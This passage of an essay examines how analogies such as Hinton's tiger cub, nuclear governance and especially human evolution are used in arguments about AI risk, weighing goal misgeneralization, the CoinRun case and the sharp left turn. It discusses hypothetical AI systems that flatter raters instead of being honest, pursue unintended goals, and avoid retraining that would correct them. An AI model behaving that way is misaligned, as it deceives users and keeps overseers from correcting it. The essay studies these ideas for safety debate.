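# When analogies mislead in arguments about AI risk and AI safety

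## What an argument by analogy claims and how it can fail

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, points to ways a less familiar case resembles it, and concludes that the two are alike in some further respect. People argue this way about most new technologies, and especially often about artificial intelligence, because much of the debate concerns future systems that nobody can examine yet. They draw comparisons with evolution, nuclear weapons, aircraft, climate change and corporations, sometimes to argue that AI is dangerous and sometimes to argue that the danger is overblown.

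Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared AI to a tiger cub in an April 2025 CBS News interview, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. "We are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub," he said, and anyone who owns one should worry unless they can be very sure that the grown animal will not want to kill them. The tiger cub is the source, or familiar case, and AI, present and future, is the target. A mapping pairs parts of the source with parts of the target: the cub with today's systems, the adult tiger with later, more capable ones, and the owner with humanity. The conclusion is that people should worry about AI unless they have strong assurance about what later systems will do.

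AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause society-wide harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Hinton put the chance that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10% to 20%. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so.

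Alignment is difficult partly because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Developers choose a measure of error, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network to reduce that error. For a language model, the basic measure is how badly it predicts text. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) points out that this measure does not capture everything the finished models can do. A low error also does not determine how a system will behave in situations unlike those it was trained on. People therefore look for familiar cases in which someone shaped a thing without fully choosing what it became, such as a hand-reared tiger.

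### When one case is evidence about another

The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced much of the vocabulary for judging such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha 2015) sets out her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are humans on the Moon. Known similarities, such as the Earth and the Moon both being spherical, make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source (the Earth) that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target (the Moon), such as the presence of humans. Hinton's comparison can be analyzed in the same way.

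| | Tiger cub | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive analogy | Weak now, strong later | Less capable now, more capable later |
| Positive analogy | Its keeper influences its behaviour without designing its drives | Its developers influence its behaviour without writing it out |
| Negative analogy | Inherits a predator's instincts | Learns from human text and from its developers' feedback |
| Neutral analogy | May attack its keeper when grown | Unknown |

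Hesse separated the horizontal relations in such a table, which are similarities between the two cases, from the vertical relations, which connect features within one case and are usually causal. The Moon's missing atmosphere is only one difference, but it decides whether humans could live there, because they need air. The Moon's roundness is a real similarity to Earth but contributes almost nothing to the argument. Counting the rows therefore wouldn't show whether the argument works. In a passage from her book quoted in Norton's *Analogy* (2011), Hesse treats an argument as weak or invalid when the known differences "tend causally to prevent" the outcome.

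She also required some observable likeness, a causal connection in the source, and no known difference in anything essential. These requirements are probably too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no cause that tied those twelve to the thirteenth, attraction to pointed rods, but his prediction was still a good one. "Essential" is also hard to define, since a difference that ruins one argument from a given source may be harmless to another from the same source.

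The psychologist Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that people understand an analogy by carrying over relations and dropping attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Their differences in size, shape and colour do not matter, and the analogy would be no stronger if both were cylinders. People also select among relations. When they compare an atom with the solar system, they keep the relation "more massive than" between the centre and the orbiting body and discard "hotter than", because mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a connected system with force, distance and orbit. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet. Gentner called this preference for connected relations systematicity.

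Her distinction between surface and structural similarity matters throughout the debate about AI. Two things are similar on the surface when they share an appearance, setting or emotional tone, and structurally similar when their parts are related in similar ways, above all in what causes what. In the comparison between a tiger cub and a chatbot, their charm is a surface similarity. The structural part of the comparison is that the keeper's control depends on being stronger than the animal and weakens as it grows.

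A close structural match can still support a bad inference. One argument by analogy holds that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Today's frozen Mars matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but life was more likely on the warmer planet because cold makes life less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to argue that systematicity is at best a fallible sign of a good analogy.

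In a 2010 book, Paul Bartha starts from the vertical relations, which connect features within each case. He requires an argument by analogy to meet two conditions. First, there must be a prior association, a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the outcome the arguer wants to infer. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. This second condition fails if there is a critical disanalogy, a difference between the two cases in something the connection depends on. Bartha gives an example from geometry. Among rectangles of a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that among boxes of a fixed surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, one lists what the proof about rectangles uses and checks whether any of it is missing in three dimensions, without considering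 how closely rectangles resemble boxes overall.

The same procedure makes Hinton's comparison easier to assess. A hand-raised tiger becomes dangerous presumably because it inherits hunting and defensive behaviour that rearing does not remove, and because an adult is strong enough for one lapse to kill. Strength alone does not explain the danger, since large dogs can also overpower their owners, yet most owners come to no harm because breeders selected for tameness over many generations. The comparison therefore depends on whether training an AI system is more like rearing one wild animal or more like breeding a tame one. Someone who fears AI may reply that gradient descent selects only for behaviour that scored well in training, and that a system can score well for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. That may be right, but it is a claim about gradient descent that the comparison with a tiger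 does not support.

Speakers often leave the causal premises of their arguments unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and checked a sample against human coders. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out about 32% of their causal premises, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. These figures cover arguments of every kind, not just analogies. But an analogy's prior association is usually a causal premise, so a listener who wants to test the analogy will often have to supply it.

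The *Dialogue* article *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that Bartha's demands rely on ambiguous notions such as "relevant" and "critical". Norton goes further and doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad. He thinks a fact about the target justifies the conclusion. When Galileo saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, he concluded that they were mountain tops, as on Earth. His conclusion was justified because shadows form in the same way in both places, and the comparison with Earth was just a convenient way to express this. Norton's account seems to fit many successful analogies, but it helps less with AI, where people usually disagree about whether the two cases share a mechanism.

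### When an analogy becomes a valid inference

An analogy yields a valid inference, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, in the special case where we know that the features two things share determine the feature being inferred. Davies and Russell worked out this condition in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987). Suppose Bob and John both own a 1982 Mustang of the same model. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's very probably is too, because we know that make, model, engine, year and condition determine a car's value. The same similarities don't let us infer that Bob's car is red if John's is, because they don't determine a car's colour.

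Davies and Russell call knowledge of this kind a determination rule. In its simplest form, a property P determines whether things have Q if either everything with P has Q or nothing with P does:

(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

A single observed case that has both P and Q rules out the right-hand half of the formula, so Q follows for anything else that has P. For properties with many possible values, F determines G if any two things with the same value of F also have the same value of G: F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y).

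Davies and Russell give the example of a computer program that has to work out Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is Italian, male, six feet tall, and speaks Italian. Jill is British, female, five feet ten, and speaks English. Giuseppe shares more traits with Jack than Jill does. But the program has the rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it ignores Giuseppe, reasons from Jill, and concludes that Jack speaks English. The rule alone doesn't give that answer, because it doesn't specify which language goes with which nationality. Jill's case links British nationality to English. Davies and Russell insist that Jill would be redundant if background knowledge already settled the question about Jack.

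An equivalent for AI might be that the training method determines whether a system keeps its goals in new situations. Someone who knew this could study one system and draw conclusions about every other system trained the same way. No one has established such a rule for neural networks, let alone one that covers both neural networks and tigers. People who argue from analogy about AI therefore have to rely on a weaker claim, that shared features make a shared outcome more probable. Davies called this statistical counterpart of determination "uniformity" in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988).

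### What people use analogies for

How close an analogy must be depends on its purpose, and it must be closest when it is meant as proof. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from measurements of water flowing through a model because equations of the same form govern both, so the result carries over within the limits of idealization. Arguments about AI rarely come near this standard, though some are worded as if they met it. On the Lex Fridman podcast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues list among his premises that perpetual motion is physically impossible and that permanent control would amount to a "perpetual safety machine". But perpetual motion is impossible because of the laws of thermodynamics, and none of the listed premises supplies a comparable law for software.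 The rest of his case does not need the comparison and can be disputed without it. He argues that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself.

An analogy used as evidence only has to make its conclusion more probable, but it still needs a prior association that plausibly carries over to the new case. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, argued on the same podcast that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Spam filters do well because junk mail arrives in bulk, the filters learn from the repetition, and a message that slips through wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time. The comparison gives LeCun's conclusion real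 support if AI manipulation is similar in those respects. But if one successful attempt could do lasting damage, there is a critical disanalogy, because a filter's occasional errors are tolerable only while they do little harm.

An existence proof requires much less. If one hand-reared tiger has mauled its keeper, that is enough to refute the claim that a careful upbringing always makes a powerful creature safe. The source only has to be a real instance of what someone called impossible. But it shows only that the thing has happened once, not how often it happens or whether it will happen with AI. Much confusion in the debate comes from people who show in this way that something is possible and then speak as though they had shown that it is likely.

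Even a superficial analogy can suggest a useful hypothesis, provided somebody then tests it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that he and his colleagues knew only from morphine. He guessed that it might also kill pain, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* reproduces a passage in which Hesse counted such suggestions among the main functions of analogy, since people know more about the source than about the target. But a bad suggestion can waste years of work. Nineteenth-century physicists who pictured atoms as tuning forks spent years searching the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

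People also treat a source as a template for an institution, as in proposals for an AI oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The technologies need not be much alike, but the institution's task has to carry over, along with the conditions that let it do the task, such as inspectors having something they can find and measure. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main finding is that many authors use the comparison in ways that do not depend on similarity. They use it as a source of vocabulary for strategic problems, warnings about failed policies, or licence to discuss ambitious proposals. If a policy succeeded for nuclear technology but would fail for AI because the two differ, that is also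 a lesson. This is a good point, although having licence to discuss a proposal is no reason to expect it to work.

Illustration requires the least of an analogy, since a speaker who only wants to make an idea clear can use any source that the audience grasps quickly. Even so, *Analogy bank for AI safety*, an online collection of such comparisons, warns that illustrations can distract. In "AI is a technology that might do more harm than good, like cigarettes", the comparison adds little, and an audience that takes it as support for the argument may start to argue about smoking.

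### Ways of failing

Cigarettes also show how an analogy can fail when the arguer is wrong about the source. Suppose someone argues that governments rightly tax tobacco to recover the extra money smokers cost taxpayers, and that they should tax AI companies because AI will impose public costs too. *Analogy bank for AI safety* cites a finding that smokers cost taxpayers less over a lifetime because they die younger. The tax on AI might still be a good idea, but this argument doesn't support it, because it is mistaken about what smokers cost.

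A prior association that does not carry over is usually harder to spot. Norton collects analogies from the history of science that looked strong at the time. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, so physicists inferred that heat is also a substance whose total amount stays constant. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work. Light behaves like sound and water waves, which both travel through a medium, so physicists posited a medium for light, the ether, which they largely abandoned after Einstein's theory of relativity. Advice to beware of weak analogies would not have helped these physicists much, because it took further experiments and theory to expose the faults.

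We can sometimes judge an analogy about AI better by asking why the source case turned out as it did. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the work on determination rules and later became a prominent voice on AI risk, parodies a sceptic who argues that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world. Calculators are harmless because they only do sums on request. A system that makes plans and carries them out over many hours lacks that safety feature, so the calculator example leaves open whether such a system is dangerous.

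When an analogy is repeated, readers can mistake an illustration for proof. Hinton made a modest claim when he told CBS News that the tiger cub was the best way to understand the situation "emotionally". Fortune (2025) repeated the comparison four months later, reporting that he had called AI a "cute tiger cub" and quoting his warning, but it left out the word "emotionally". Readers of the later version could easily take the comparison for a description of how AI systems work.

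The remaining faults are in how people count analogies, and a little probability makes them easier to see. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if it is false. To update on the evidence, one multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If someone considers a hypothesis as likely as not, the odds are 1 to 1, and evidence with a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

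One hypothesis about AI is that developers will lose control of advanced systems. Suppose any given historical source supports this hypothesis with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. These numbers are invented, and they may overstate how much evidence a single loose analogy provides. If one source drawn at random supports the hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which would raise a person's credence in the hypothesis from 50% to 60%.

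Suppose next that a speaker mentions a tiger cub, a lion cub and a baby chimpanzee. A listener who treats them as independent multiplies 1.5 by itself three times, gets about 3.4, and reaches 77%. But all three rest on one fact, that hand-raised wild animals keep dangerous instincts. If that fact is irrelevant to AI, all three comparisons fail together, so the listener should have stopped at 60%. Textbooks often advise that several analogies for the same conclusion make it stronger, but this is true only to the extent that the sources could have turned out differently from one another.

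Selection does more damage. Let the speaker look through ten independent sources and present one that agrees with the hypothesis. The audience learns only that at least one of the ten agreed, and this was almost certain either way:

- if the hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one supporter is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999;
- if it is false, the probability is 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.9940.

When a speaker searches ten sources for one that supports their claim, the likelihood ratio is about 1.006, which moves a person from 50% to roughly 50.15%. The source they present may be accurate in every detail, and may be the same one a random draw would have produced, but it is still very weak evidence because the speaker would have found something to present in nearly any case. An opponent could find a contrary source among the same ten just as easily. Searching even three sources lowers the ratio from 1.5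 to about 1.19.

People can select an analogy without dishonesty, and without noticing, when they recall the first vivid case that fits their view. They have many to choose from. According to *Analogy bank for AI safety*, Matthijs Maas's review of comparisons for AI, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, identified 55 frames, including AI as a brain, a tool and a weapon.

The speaker can recover the loss by reporting the whole search. Under the same assumptions, seven supporting sources and three opposing ones give a ratio of 1.5⁴, about 5.1, which moves a person from 50% to 84%. Five of each give a ratio of exactly 1, which leaves the person at 50%. For this to work, the speaker has to fix the reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies will serve as the guide, before looking at how those cases turned out. People can dispute that choice. Wild animals raised by hand, all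 animals people have kept, and all powerful things people have made could each be defended as the class for Hinton's tiger, but they would give very different frequencies.

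## Evolution and the goals of trained systems

AI researchers have probably argued about the analogy with natural selection more than any other. It compares natural selection to the training process and humans to the trained system. The argument is that humans came to want things other than what selection favoured in their ancestors, so developers should expect the systems they train to want things they did not intend. The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. *The Selfish Machine* examines a separate argument, that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection.

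### The argument in the book

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. In chapter four of the book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. As *IABIED Book Review* retells the story, one alien expects humans to care only about fitness, and so to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to produce children. The other expects them to acquire drives that usually went along with fitness, such as a liking for tasty food, and to keep following those drives after they learn what fitness is. The second alien is right, since humans invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and has no calories, and they use contraception.

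Without the aliens, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, such as ice cream and sex with contraception.
3. This happened because selection acts on outward results. It preserves any inner drive that leads to surviving offspring, whether or not the drive aims at offspring.
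4. Gradient descent also acts on outward results, namely how well a network's output scores.
5. Trained AI systems will therefore want things that nobody intended.

In Bartha's terms, the causal claim about outward results is the prior association, and most of the dispute is about whether it carries over to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the claim with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of their book's online supplement. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and pass on its genes, but real squirrels plausibly hoard because they want to, without knowing that it will leave them with food later.

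The book then imagines a company that trains a chatbot called Mink to delight users so that the company can charge them more. Whatever goal Mink ends up with, delighted users satisfy it fairly well during training, much as berries satisfied our ancestors' liking for sweetness. The book suggests that a more powerful Mink might satisfy its goal better with strings of text that mean nothing to people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a less exotic possibility, in which an AI drugs people so that they express happiness.

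The argument is older than the book, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues put it in technical terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In their terms, the training process is the base optimizer, and the measure it improves is the base objective. A trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal is a mesa-optimizer, and that goal is its mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers want. Natural selection is then a base optimizer with fitness as its base objective, and humans are mesa-optimizers with objectives of their own.

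This vocabulary helps explain why a mismatch can survive training. If the intended goal and another goal lead to the same action on every training example, the measured error is the same for both, so it does not steer gradient descent towards the intended one. Which goal the network acquires then depends on other factors, such as a bias in the training process towards simpler solutions.

*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 case in which researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, they always put the coin at the end of the level. When they later moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Putting the coin in random places during training makes the intended goal easier to learn, because running to the end no longer always earns the reward.

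### What humans came to want

How far humans have strayed from maximizing genetic fitness depends on whether one looks at their motives or their numbers. It's hard to deny that they want things other than fitness. Few men try to donate to as many sperm banks as possible, although it would be an easy way to spread their genes. It's less clear that selection failed in terms of reproduction, since there are more than eight billion people and most parents care a great deal about their children.

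Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the drives would have been very hard to predict. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of their book, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases this as the general claim that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. That seems too strong, because someone who knew how our ancestors lived could have predicted that humans would like sugar, fat, salt and sex.

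Yudkowsky answers that such a person might have predicted that people would like raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but would not have predicted ice cream. In 2025 a blogger served the dish, using rendered rather than raw fat, to about ten fellow writers. All six who filled in a survey rated it at least 7 out of 10, and two liked it more than ice cream. This is weak evidence, because they were volunteers and the dish was a novelty, and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that supermarkets don't stock it. But it suggests that the kind of thing people want was easier to predict than the particular product.

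Being able to predict roughly what goals an AI system will have may not be reassuring. The human taste for sweetness evolved because it led people to calories, and it predictably makes them like sucralose, which provides almost none. Similarly, a developer could correctly predict that a system will pursue something close to user approval but fail to foresee the most efficient way of getting it.

### Separate training runs

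When a trained AI system goes wrong in use, a finished network has met inputs unlike those in its training. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), objects that nothing like this happened to humans. (The title refers to a hypothesis about sudden jumps in AI ability, which people also use evolution to support.) Modern people inherited a genome, but each of them grew a new brain that learned from modern surroundings, not one that had formed on the savannah and then moved to a city.

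Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. If a developer trains two fresh copies of a system on different data, it should be no surprise that they behave differently, and the difference is no evidence of how either would behave outside its own training. On this view, comparing humans on the savannah with humans in the supermarket does not show, as the argument requires, a single system whose goals looked right until its circumstances changed.

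The objection works better for some desires than for others. Newborn babies already prefer sweet tastes, so the liking for sugar is a product of selection. Even if the rest of the brain is new, that liking now operates under conditions unlike those that shaped it. A person's moral views or favourite novels depend much more on what has happened to them since birth, so Pope's description fits those well.

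People disagree about how much evolution settles in advance. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked users of the forum LessWrong how the two processes compare. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the reward function that drives it. He contrasted this with a school of thought associated with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which holds that learning within a lifetime plays a smaller part. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that school. If he is right about both the brain and their view of it, part of the argument over AI comes from a disagreement about human psychology.

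*IABIED Book Review* defends the evolution comparison by pointing out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, also has two levels. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model would correspond to the reward circuitry that evolution built, and the chatbot's training to a lifetime of learning. The parallel holds only in part, because developers fit the reward model directly to human judgments and can replace it when it causes trouble, while natural selection could alter our reward circuitry only through how many descendants people left.

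### Human learning as the source

Pope thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much more informative analogy than evolution. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue the same way in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Selection can act only on the genome, which contains none of what an organism learns. Gradient descent and the brain's learning rule both act directly on the connections that produce behaviour, so the link between training and behaviour should be closer than in evolution. They write "You do get what you train for" about a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, because one can predict quite reliably that the child will come to think so too.

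The example suits Barnett and colleagues' argument. Medieval Christians learned that charging interest was a sin, and some merchants who had learned this wrote contracts that disguised interest as something else. People also learn their culture's values with the help of inherited dispositions, such as imitating others and caring about their approval. A neural network may have no equivalent, which would be a critical difference if upbringing works because of those dispositions. Barnett and colleagues have shown that training can instil a value in people, but showing the same for neural networks would require evidence about networks.

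Human learning also differs from AI training in a way that favours the optimists. AI developers choose what they reward, although they may choose badly, whereas nobody chooses what a child's brain finds rewarding. Humiliating someone or getting away with cheating can feel good, and parents have to work against this.

### Selective breeding

Animal breeders also choose what to reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2022 that breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection, which he considered fairly weak because people can deliberately shape training. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, their descendants would quite likely have both traits, at least up to the current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme, it might break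 down only at a level of ability far beyond that. Christiano was describing a thought experiment, and he called the conclusion it suggests tentative.

Dogs are the closest real case, since people selected them for how they behaved around people and mostly got the behaviour they wanted. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. Dogs don't try to maximize their genetic fitness in every setting, but it would be odd to call them a failure for that. Similarly, a developer usually wants an AI system to behave well, not to pursue its training reward at any cost.

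A member of MIRI's staff, speaking only for himself, replied that selection controls only the traits it acts on. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. The coat's visibility to humans didn't affect the hunt, so selection didn't reduce it. Developers may likewise fail to remove dangerous traits that their tests cannot detect. Dog breeders have an advantage because they make small changes to an animal whose main traits they already know, yet they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe. Developers of neural networks don't start from anything so familiar, and the result could differ from what they expect in far more ways.

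This is a good reply to anyone who finds the example of dogs simply reassuring. But the comparison with breeding also understates what developers can do. They can give a network billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and no breeder could produce a dog that speaks fluent English. Breeding can change dogs only within a narrow range, which limits both how much the results can surprise breeders and how much breeders can control them.

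The other weakness of the dog analogy is that no breeder has ever had to trust a dog more capable than its owner. A superintelligent dog that kept a dog's affections might find humans disappointing and replace us with better owners. Breeders who increased intelligence gradually could check for this along the way, but they have never had to, so we can't infer from dog breeding whether they would succeed.

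The sources differ in several respects at once, and none of the three biological ones matches gradient descent in all of them.

| Process | What it selects or changes | Who sets the criterion | How fine the updates are | Can the criterion be represented in what changes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Genes, through the organisms that carry them | Nobody; it follows from which organisms reproduce | Coarse: gene frequencies shift over generations | No; the genome holds no concept of fitness |
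| Selective breeding | Genes, through the choice of parents | The breeder | Coarse: one choice of parents per generation | No; the genome holds no concept of the breeder's aims |
| Human learning | Connections in one brain | Inherited reward circuitry; parents and culture influence the experiences | Fine: many small changes throughout life | Partly; a child can understand what its parents want |
| Gradient descent | The weights of one network | The developers, through data and rewards | Fine: every weight can change after each batch of data | Yes in large language models, which can describe their developers' aims |

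### Understanding a goal and having it

Another objection is based on the last column. Natural selection could not have given humans the goal of maximizing fitness, because a genome cannot encode that concept. It could only instill simpler drives that correlated with fitness, such as hunger and lust. A large language model can explain inclusive genetic fitness on request and give a reasonable account of what its developers want from it. Training can therefore make use of a model's existing concept of the intended goal, which selection could not do with humans.

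Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the book's supplement, they point out that a person can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. A system can likewise learn to predict and imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. Humans now understand fitness, but they have not adopted it as their goal and still use contraception.

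That last example is weaker than it looks because biologists formulated inclusive fitness only in 1964, long after selection had shaped our drives. Selection has had almost no chance to act on people who knew the concept, let alone to favour those who made it their goal. Developers, by contrast, keep training a language model after it has learned what they want, so gradient descent can strengthen connections between that knowledge and the model's behaviour if doing so improves the score.

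Training can also strengthen other connections that improve the score equally well. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes this point about RLHF, writing that if slaveholders had done the rating, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. If a system has learned both what its raters like to hear and that it isn't true, it gets more reward for flattery than for honesty. What it has learned about people's wishes would then make it better at flattery. A system that represents its developers' aims can adopt them, but rewarding its behaviour does not guarantee that it will.

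*IABIED Book Review* notes that many people would refuse a change to their brains that made them care only about fitness, because their present goals would suffer. An AI system with the wrong goal would have the same reason to avoid retraining that would correct it. This is plausible if the system plans ahead and knows it is in training, but nothing about evolution implies that it would do either.

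### Whether finer control makes AI safer

Both sides agree that gradient descent works on much finer detail than natural selection, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Barnett and colleagues argue that this finer control makes training data a good predictor of behaviour. In their view, human desires were bound to be hard to foresee because natural selection shaped them by crude means, so that difficulty is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce.

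Yudkowsky and Soares think the small size of the human genome may have helped make people friendly. The genome has about three billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and it has to specify a whole body and brain. A complete set of rules for when lying is advantageous would not fit. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and a simple way to build an animal that looks like a good friend is to build one that is a good friend. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights, so a trained model can store a huge number of conversational patterns and produce friendly-sounding output without needing to be friendly.

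These two claims are compatible. Fine control could make a system behave very predictably on familiar inputs while leaving its motives, and so its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, less like a friendly human's. But the account of friendship is a guess about human evolution, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists are still exploring how such traits arose. They also accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, and nobody has shown that this bias is too weak for the shortcut to work.

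Their account also makes the original argument harder to rely on. On the same page, they warn against generic biological analogies for AI because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. They can consistently hold that both processes produce unintended goals. But if a difference in fineness between the two processes can change whether a mind becomes honest, it may also change how often a mind ends up with unintended goals, and we can't learn from evolution whether they become more or less common.

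### From possible to likely

Some of the listed differences matter less than they seem to. In response to the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected that evolution selected for fitness, never for organisms that cared about fitness. Harms replies that the same is true of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it does, not for what it believes. The blogger also asked what an AI's equivalent of liking sex would be. Harms suggests habits that went along with good scores in training, such as being polite or getting people to click the like button.

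Harms concedes that it matters to have "a real intelligent designer that can check, anticipate, and adapt". Evolution could not foresee condoms, whereas developers can try to train for situations that have not yet arisen. But he doubts developers will foresee enough of these situations. His example is an uploaded human mind that edits itself until it wants only to do accounting. He estimates that approximately none of a language model's training deals with how to treat such a being.

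The philosopher William MacAskill argues that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in a wide range of situations, including some designed to make it fail, and can partly inspect its internal workings. He thinks evolution is a good way to show laypeople that you don't automatically get what you trained for, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Defenders of the book answer that he leaves out the chapter's other claims, that some flaws will stay hidden until a system has reflected on its goals or built other AIs, and that developers won't be able to patch them all. This is a fair defence of the book, but it means that evolution supports only part of the argument, and the claims about hidden flaws need separate support.

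The step from unintended goals to disastrous ones is also disputed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *IABIED Book Review* explains that this is partly because goals compatible with human flourishing are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. On this reasoning, we can predict that an AI's goals will be bad for us without knowing what they will be, just as one can be sure of losing a lottery without knowing which number will win. Critics answer that similar counting would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and nearly all of them go wildly wrong elsewhere, yet large networks often predict new cases well because gradient descent doesn't choose at random. This defeats the simple counting argument, but a bias towards simple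 solutions doesn't guarantee that training finds the intended one. In CoinRun, the intended goal was to reach the coin, but running to the end of the level was arguably simpler.

Human evolution is weak evidence about how often training goes wrong. If it were a random draw from the same reference class as AI training, and we counted it as a failure, it would favour a failure rate of 90% over one of 10% by nine to one. But people chose this case because of how it turned out, and the differences in the table are reasons to doubt that the two belong in one class. Including squirrels and peacocks adds little evidence, because natural selection produced all these species, so they are no more independent of one another than the three hand-raised animals.

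The argument succeeds as an existence proof. A process that selects on outward results can produce a capable creature that pursues something else, even after the creature has learned what the process favoured. Good scores in training therefore don't guarantee the intended goal, and CoinRun shows the same thing in a system trained with rewards. Neither case shows how often this will happen in advanced AI systems, or how much harm it would do.

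## Evolution and sudden jumps in ability

People also use human evolution to argue about how fast AI will improve. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains for millions of years with little effect on the rest of the world. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, their descendants were building cities and flying to the Moon. AI abilities might jump in the same way, too fast for work on alignment to keep up. The source is the same as in the argument about goals, but the prior association is different, because it has to connect steady pressure on a mind with a sudden jump in what that mind can do.

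Nate Soares named this idea the sharp left turn in 2022. His hypothesis is that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalize widely while its alignment does not. The argument from human history runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection kept acting on brains, with no foresight and no understanding of intelligence.
2. One species became able to master fields that selection had never prepared it for. Humans reached the Moon without first going through many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died out.
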